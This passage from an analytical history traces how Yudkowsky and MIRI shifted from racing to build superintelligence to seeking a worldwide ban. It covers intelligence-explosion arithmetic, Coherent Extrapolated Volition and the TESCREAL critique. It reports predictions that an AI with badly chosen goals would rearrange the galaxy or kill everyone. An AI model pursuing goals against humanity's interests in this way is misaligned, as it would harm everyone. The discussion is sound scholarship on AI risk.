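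According to the bulletin, the donors "realize the extraordinary utility" of the institute's work. That description may be accurate, but it comes from a fundraiser who hoped they would give again, not from the donors themselves. Evans, at least, remained a supporter. In the winter of 2010, long after Peter Thiel had become a donor, Evans and the programmer Jaan Tallinn offered to match gifts to the institute up to $125,000.

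## Which commitments survived the turn to risk

In 2000, Yudkowsky told Vita-More that he and his colleagues were there to build the superintelligence. In 2010, the year of Evans and Tallinn's matching offer, the institute rewrote the purpose on its tax return. Timelines records that the new purpose was partly to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". By 2025, MIRI was asking governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

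Yudkowsky still holds some of the beliefs he set out in the Principles and the Plan, and he gave up the others at different times over more than twenty years. On his website, he dismisses everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier, including both documents, as "completely obsolete", which is too sweeping.

### The decisive event

On the same web page, which mentions a book due in late 2006, Yudkowsky repeats the creed's central claim. He expects technology to break the upper limit on intelligence soon by historical standards, and thinks the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence from Earth. He argues that such a mind would protect its original goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

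In 2016 Yudkowsky told John Horgan, in a Scientific American interview, that "Singularity" had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings and that he had stopped using it. He also rejected much of what other people meant by it. He did not think anyone could predict the date of AI from the growth of computing power, or that people merging with machines would be the first superhuman minds. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. The only threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and he said nobody had a graph showing how far away it was.

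In the same interview, he returned to the question on which he had given ground to Hanson in 1998. Suppose that an AI makes an improvement of size d to itself, and that this makes it clever enough to find another of size k × d, then one of size k² × d, and so on. If k is less than 1, the improvements add up to a limited total:

d + kd + k²d + … = d / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the AI gains a total of twice its first improvement and then stops. If k is 0.9, the total is ten times the first improvement. Yudkowsky called this kind of outcome a fizzle. If k stays at 1.1, the fifty-first improvement is about 117 times as large as the first and the process keeps accelerating, which he called an explosion.

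Nobody has measured k, so he argued from indirect evidence. Chess programs did not run into diminishing returns when they passed the human level. Human brains are not vastly bigger than those of chimpanzees. And natural selection could not have kept adding small improvements to the brain unless each had brought a noticeable benefit. This evidence counts against the idea that intelligence gets much harder to improve just above the human level. It is weaker evidence about k itself, because programmers improved the chess programs and natural selection improved the brain, so neither was redesigning itself.

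In the Principles, Yudkowsky had named no fact that would weaken the case for a Singularity. In 2016 he at least described a possible world in which MIRI's work was a waste of money that could have bought mosquito nets. In that world, there might be no intelligence explosion, the methods that control weak AIs might also work on strong ones, or every sufficiently advanced AI might turn out to be nice. He considered this world "just a fond dream".

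### Desirable, with an "if"

The definition of a Singularitarian begins with the belief that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable. Once Yudkowsky had stopped expecting such a mind to work out what is right and do it, he could hold that belief only with a condition. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) states that condition. If programmers give self-improving machines "stable, beneficial goals", their arrival could bring "unprecedented well-being to Earth and beyond". The plan lists safety as the institute's first value and compares safety precautions to the extra strength that engineers build into a bridge.

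By the time of the Horgan interview, the emphasis had shifted to what a good outcome required. Yudkowsky said that outcomes were "not good by default". He thought people could make them good, but only through hard work that those in charge might have no immediate incentive to do. He said it was false to tell the public that the world was already on course for "great and wonderful times".

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in a fundraising appeal, MIRI 2025). They add that they are not exaggerating. In a post of 12 May, MIRI (2026) is slightly more guarded, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if someone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

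Both statements leave open what a superintelligence built with much better methods would do. The 2011 and 2025 sentences are logically compatible, since the first is about machines with good goals and the second is about machines whose makers don't know how to give them good goals. But a reader of the first would probably want to help with the project, while a reader of the second would want to stop it.

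### Death

Yudkowsky's hatred of death became more personal after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen on 1 November 2004. Yudkowsky (2004) told three transhumanist mailing lists about the death on 18 November. In the Principles, he had wanted his four grandparents to stay alive until Apotheosis. He now wrote that he used to say he would still have four living grandparents when the last star in the Milky Way burned out, but did not think he would say it any more. All four were still alive, but even a successful Singularity would come too late for his brother.

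He used the same figure as in the Principles, 150,000 deaths a day, and converted time into lives. The figure works out at about 104 a minute, so that

30 minutes × 104 = 3,120 deaths

and he could write that the attack on the World Trade Center "killed half an hour". Every person whom the cryonics organizations had ever frozen came to about one minute. The message itself, he wrote, had taken twenty thousand lives to write, which is a little over three hours.

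These conversions treat all deaths alike, as the Apotheosis passage did, but he now had a reply to the complaint that nobody feels that way about strangers. He wrote that people mourn for a while, then carry on, and that this "underreaction" leaves them poorly able to understand even one death. He was shocked when his grandmother suggested giving Yehuda's wine cork collection to his fourteen-year-old sister, so that she could one day tell her children about him. His grandmother had lost people before and knew how to cope, and he asked why she was not fighting death with everything she had.

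He gave $1,800 to the institute, following a Jewish custom of giving to charity on behalf of the dead. For readers who objected to the institute, he suggested the Methuselah Foundation, which supported biomedical research on aging. So in 2004 he still saw the institute as partly an "anti-death charity". In its 2025 appeal, MIRI asked for money to stop a machine from killing everyone and did not mention old age.

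Apotheosis also survived, though Yudkowsky found a new use for it. In January 2009 he finished a series of posts on "Fun Theory", the study of what would make a future worth living in. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, dates his overview of the series to the 25th and a summary called "31 Laws of Fun" to the 26th. The passage reproduced in Alignment Forum's *Fun Theory* starts from a complaint by George Orwell and others that authors never manage to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky worried that this failure could "drain off motivation to work on the project". The old purpose of Apotheosis was likewise to give people something to hope for.

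Fun Theory gained a new use as a warning. According to the summary on LessWrong, its details help a reader see how many different things a good life requires, and therefore how worthless a galaxy would be if a machine with randomly chosen goals rearranged it. A good future is a narrow target, so someone has to choose the machine's goals precisely, and Yudkowsky's detailed description of paradise made it easier to see how a programmer could fail.

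He also stopped promising forever. The Principles had offered life "not for a billion years, or ten-to-the-billionth years, but forever". In 2016, when Horgan asked about immortality, Yudkowsky said that "literal immortality seems hard" and gave a reason based on counting. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros. A person who lives for a googolplex years without repeating himself has to pass through at least that many different mental states. If his mind consists of n parts that can each be on or off, it has 2ⁿ possible states, so

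2ⁿ ≥ 10^googol, which means n ≥ about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰

and he said that so many parts would not fit into the observable region of the universe. He wanted to live one more day, expected to want the same tomorrow, and inferred that he wanted to live forever. But he admitted that he could not really imagine himself a trillion years on.

### A benefit for everyone

Globalism required Singularitarians to share humanity's fate but gave humanity no say in it. Yudkowsky (2004) tried to provide one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The paper, dated May 2004, six months before his brother's death, describes what he would have a Friendly AI do once he knew how to build it.

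Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and what Fred would ask for if he knew the facts his volition. An AI that followed Fred's decision would give him an empty box. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that the AI determine and carry out the volition of humankind, meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

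People would still disagree after all this, so the AI was to act only where their volitions "cohere". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%, so this was not a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's volitions proved too chaotic to predict, it was to call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

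Two days after writing out these rules, he demoted them. He now thought he should design only a starting point, an "initial dynamic", that would first find out what sort of AI people would want in its place. Rules that required a compromise on every change might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He left the old version in the paper to show that he was still working things out, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

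Yudkowsky argued against simply writing down good principles for an AI, because human beings have hundreds of drives. For the sake of argument, he numbered them up to 245. If a programmer managed to give an AI only the first ten, it would disregard the other 235. It might, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. And if the programmer's ten principles contained a mistake, nobody could correct it afterwards.

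The paper limits the builders much more than the Principles do. Yudkowsky wrote that they were "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve "to cast a vote larger than anyone else". In January 2000, he had asked who should decide how to program the final AI and answered, "Well, me, of course". He tested the new rule by imagining that al-Qaeda was writing the AI. He would advise its programmers to distrust their present opinions and include the whole world in the calculation. They would want an atheist programmer to do the same, so he took the advice himself. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. In the Plan, he had been afraid that directors would lose their nerve at that moment.

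But the AI would consult predictions about people instead of asking them. Yudkowsky saw the danger of one person doing this to another, and wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He exempted the AI from this rule because he thought it could predict people better than a politician can and would have no evolved urge to meddle. He also acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers would have to decide what counts as a volition, and launch the machine, before anyone's volition had any effect.

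In the revised Principles of 2001, he had hoped that a friendly superintelligence might respect every individual's choices. In the 2004 paper, he rejected individual volition as a starting point because it could never lead to anything else. He argued that a collective decision could set individuals free, but that once each person had a separate wish, no one would have the power to change how the wishes interacted. He worried especially about infants, because six-month-olds have no wish to grow into adults. He expected most people to want babies to become human beings anyway, and was prepared to let a majority overrule strict individualism. This was a considerable concession for someone who had come to the subject through the Extropians.

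### Whether the institute should build it

Until 2006, the institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The wording then changed every few years. Timelines quotes three later versions from the tax returns, and the 2011 plan adds a fourth:

- **2007 to 2009:** "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to support research and a research community.
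- **2010 to 2012:** "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to support research, and to make it likelier that humanity survives.
- **August 2011, in the strategic plan:** "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."
- **2013 to 2015:** to ensure that this creation "has a positive impact", by doing research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", implementing such an intelligence with "humane, stable goals".

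In 2007 the institute still planned to build the AI itself. In 2010 it planned to develop the theory, and in 2011 it planned to look after the creation of AI, possibly by someone else. In 2013 it again listed building AI among its plans, but last and only if needed.

The institute's activities changed along with the wording on its tax forms, which suggests that the new wording reflected more than a new director's preference. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, led the work, and Google paid for eleven interns to join him that summer. The institute then lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010, the year the institute added "theory" to its statement of purpose. In April 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, announced that the institute would do less public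 outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

In 2004, Yudkowsky still expected to build a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagined his colleagues finding the money and the people, solving the technical problems and setting it in motion. In 2016, he told Horgan that MIRI's mission was to do research that people in thirty years would "desperately wish" had begun thirty years earlier.

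MIRI has since reduced even its research. In December 2025, it had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team, and continued only "a small amount" of technical work on AI alignment. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly on governance. It hoped to raise $6 million toward that budget and raised just over $1.8 million.

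MIRI says that its main focus from 2000 until about 2022 was technical research to make it possible to build AIs "without catastrophic outcomes". This describes the second half of the period well, but it poorly describes the institute's first months, when Yudkowsky still believed his moral proof and the catastrophes in the institute's plans mostly involved nanotechnology.

### From racing to stopping

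Yudkowsky did not slow down at first when he discovered that superintelligence is dangerous. When he told the mailing lists about his brother's death, he quoted his friend Michael Wilson's response, "We shall have to work faster," and added that he would welcome only similar condolences. One subscriber, Kwame Porter-Robinson, replied that he would rather say "smarter" than "faster".

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains why Yudkowsky was still in a hurry, though his reason had changed since the Principles. In 2000, he wanted to get to superintelligence before someone built a nanotechnological weapon. In 2004, he wanted to get there before a careless AI project did. He expected computers to keep getting cheaper, so that each year it would take less skill to destroy the world by building an AI through trial and error. Cheaper computers would not make it any easier to make an AI friendly.

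The argument for racing depends on a difference between two chances. Let g be the chance that things go well if a careful group builds the first superintelligence, and b the chance if a rival gets its way first. Winning the race is worth

g − b

In early 2000, when Yudkowsky called an AI's motives a coinflip, g was about one half. The race was against a war that nobody would survive, so b was zero and racing looked clearly worthwhile. In 2004 the rival was a careless programmer, b was again close to zero, and g depended on solving Friendly AI. But if the careful group can't solve it either, g is also close to zero, so winning is worth almost nothing and hurrying only brings the disaster forward.

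Yudkowsky had already accepted half of this in 2004. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI, and he answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, because the outcome would be "exactly the same" and they were more likely to get there first. If nobody can build a good superintelligence, it doesn't matter who builds one, which removes one of the reasons for haste under Solidarity, where he had feared that delay would leave the key technologies to terrorists.

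His confidence in the careful group lasted much longer. In 2016, he told Horgan that if he were king of the world, he would respond to AI with a Manhattan Project on an island, with pay to match the best hedge funds, where researchers could work on parts of the problem without their publications "automatically moving us closer to the end of the world". He was still in a race, but by now he also feared that progress itself would help the wrong side. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research secret by default, and in December 2020 it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 was progressing slowly and that it needed to change course, according to Timelines. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster.

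Yudkowsky once wanted to quadruple the speed of AI research to win a race of his own. In 2023, MIRI made an international halt its first policy objective, and its 2025 fundraising appeal describes the competition between AI companies as a "suicide race".

### Laws against building it

Nonsuppression lasted even longer than the hurry to build, and part of it remains in the Scientific American interview. Yudkowsky said that he was not an absolute libertarian, but if he were king, he would mostly make it easier to employ people, build houses and copy old books. He did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous", unless he had magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime".

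Seven years later, he proposed such laws. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In Time magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to track sales of the specialized chips and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a data center in defiance of the ban, other countries should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike.

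A Singularitarian could not have proposed this ban without violating the principle of Nonsuppression. Yudkowsky allowed exceptions only for suppressing the spread of dangerous technologies that already existed and for acting against projects that deliberately moved against one's own. Neither exception covers a ban on the development of something that does not yet exist by laboratories that are not working against one's own project, and in the Principles he called such a policy "suicide".

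His strongest old argument was that banning a technology leaves it to outlaws. MIRI at least takes this argument seriously in its proposals. If a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, a ban in the Western democracies alone would be useless, so MIRI wants a worldwide agreement and ways to check that countries obey it. Its Technical Governance Team first studied whether anyone could monitor the computing power that matters for advanced AI. The team has since worked on how to verify what chips are doing, and its members helped write a draft treaty for the book's website.

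*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) developed the draft into a fuller proposal, which would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving people the safe applications they already have. The younger Yudkowsky had expected any law restricting one technology to grow until it covered them all. The proposal answers that worry, at least on paper, by applying only to AI.

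His 2016 doubt is harder to answer. Companies now train their best systems on huge collections of specialized chips, which inspectors can count more easily than ordinary computers. But if researchers keep getting the same results from less hardware, a limit that works today will be too generous in ten years. Yudkowsky anticipated this and proposed in Time lowering the limit as methods improved. Eventually, it would cover the ubiquitous computers that ordinary people own.

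MIRI has kept to this position in 2026. The post of 12 May presents the widespread calls for a prohibition as a response to the danger. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, went to Yale to debate "Should superintelligence be banned?" but held a public conversation instead because his opponent's travel was delayed. The same newsletter links to a memo on China, whose government, according to MIRI, has "consistently signaled a willingness" to discuss global rules since at least 2017. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had mentioned China as a place the project might move to if American regulations became too inconvenient.

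### Whether the halt is permanent

MIRI asks for a halt, but does not ask that superintelligence never be built. The word "premature" in the title of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is deliberate, since the agreement would stop development only "until AI development can proceed without these risks". The book's prediction likewise applies to AI built with current techniques and present understanding.

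MIRI allows for a superintelligence eventually but no longer campaigns for one. Its 2025 appeal describes the goal as helping humanity make "smart and sober decisions" about smarter-than-human AI. A copy of its "About" page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives a purely defensive purpose, to help prevent human extinction. Neither contains anything like the 2011 promise of unprecedented well-being.

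How much the "until" means depends on who decides that the risks are gone. If the test is proof that nothing can go wrong, no technology would pass it. If a committee of governments decides, it could lift the halt too soon under pressure from whichever country expected to benefit most. A supporter of the creed and someone who never wants a superintelligence could both sign the agreement today and discover their disagreement only when somebody claimed to have met the condition.

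### The commitments compared

| Commitment | In the creed, 1999 to 2001 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is the decisive event | It would transform everything | 2016: strong self-improvement is the only threshold Yudkowsky cares about. 2025: everyone dies if anyone builds it with current methods | Kept, without the word "Singularity" |
| It is desirable | Part of the definition of a Singularitarian | 2011: good if its goals are good. 2025: lethal by default | Altered |
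| Death is an evil to end | 150,000 deaths a day | 2004: the essay on Yehuda. 2009: Fun Theory | Kept by Yudkowsky, missing from MIRI's recent appeals |
| The benefit must reach everyone | Share the fate of humanity | 2004: the AI follows the volition of humankind, and its builders get no extra vote | Kept and strengthened |
| The institute should build it | "We're here to build the superintelligence" | 2007: develop it. 2010: develop the theory. 2013: build "as necessary". 2025: prevent it | Dropped in stages |
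| It should come as fast as possible | Beat nanotechnology | 2004: beat careless AI projects. 2023: halt | Reversed |
| Technology should not be suppressed | Banning development is "suicide" | 2016: laws could not delay AI for long. 2023 to 2026: a worldwide ban | Reversed for superintelligence |

### One ideology or a broken belief?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, see much less change in the turn to risk. In a 2024 paper in First Monday, they grouped Singularitarianism with transhumanism, Extropianism, longtermism and three other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements overlap in members and ideals, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and explain why so many people treat general AI as a goal that needs no defense. On this view, people who want to hurry AI and people who fear it belong to one tradition, because both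 hope for a technological utopia, though they disagree about how to reach it safely.

The rows marked "kept" support these critics. Yudkowsky still thinks that one invention will decide everything, and he never stopped wanting to abolish death. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* even counts future lives on a cosmic scale, which these critics find most objectionable. Yudkowsky wrote there of "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" and of stars and galaxies becoming our cities, and he thought six billion lives might seem to matter little by comparison. He added that those six billion matter especially, because they carry the values from which the rest would grow. The table has no bearing on the claim about eugenics, which concerns the movement's ancestors.

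Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as fast as possible in 2000 and a worldwide ban on it in 2023. If the same ideology led him to both demands, it can't explain either one by itself. The main change was in his belief about what a superintelligence would do. Someone who shared all his hopes but kept his earlier belief would still want it built as fast as possible. The difference between the two demands also matters to people who share none of his hopes, since they too have to live with whether governments permit or forbid superintelligence.

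Yudkowsky himself treats the change of belief as central. He wrote in 2004 that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality, which led him to think he only needed to build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". He said he was twenty before he acknowledged that the problem existed. The change of belief explains the row on desirability very well. It also explains why he cared so much about limiting the programmers' influence, since a machine that found the right values by itself would not have needed such limits.

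But he did not change his views all at once. By 2003 he had stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be good, but in 2004 he was still planning to build one. The institute still had building one among its purposes in 2013, and he was still doubtful about laws in 2016. Losing his first belief made him hurry to build a friendly superintelligence rather than just any superintelligence. He asked for a halt only after he had also lost confidence that he or anyone else could build a friendly one in time. This was closer to admitting that twenty years of work had not succeeded than to the change of business plan that MIRI's phrase "we've pivoted" suggests.

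When Horgan called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that this was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He argued that whether an AI's improvements to itself speed up or fizzle out depends on facts about algorithms, and that some people will be escapists in either case. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in a closet, which is best answered by opening the door and looking. The reply works just as well against anyone who dismisses the danger of AI because of where the fear came from. But it doesn't support the fear itself, because nobody can yet check whether the fear is justified without building the AI.

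The two sides now recommend some of the same things. Gebru and Torres urged researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, which engineers can test, and to stop trying to build an all-purpose intelligence that nobody can test properly. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would keep the safe applications and halt the advance toward superintelligence. A government that followed either proposal would close many of the same laboratories. But Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up the goal, while MIRI's draft would only postpone it.
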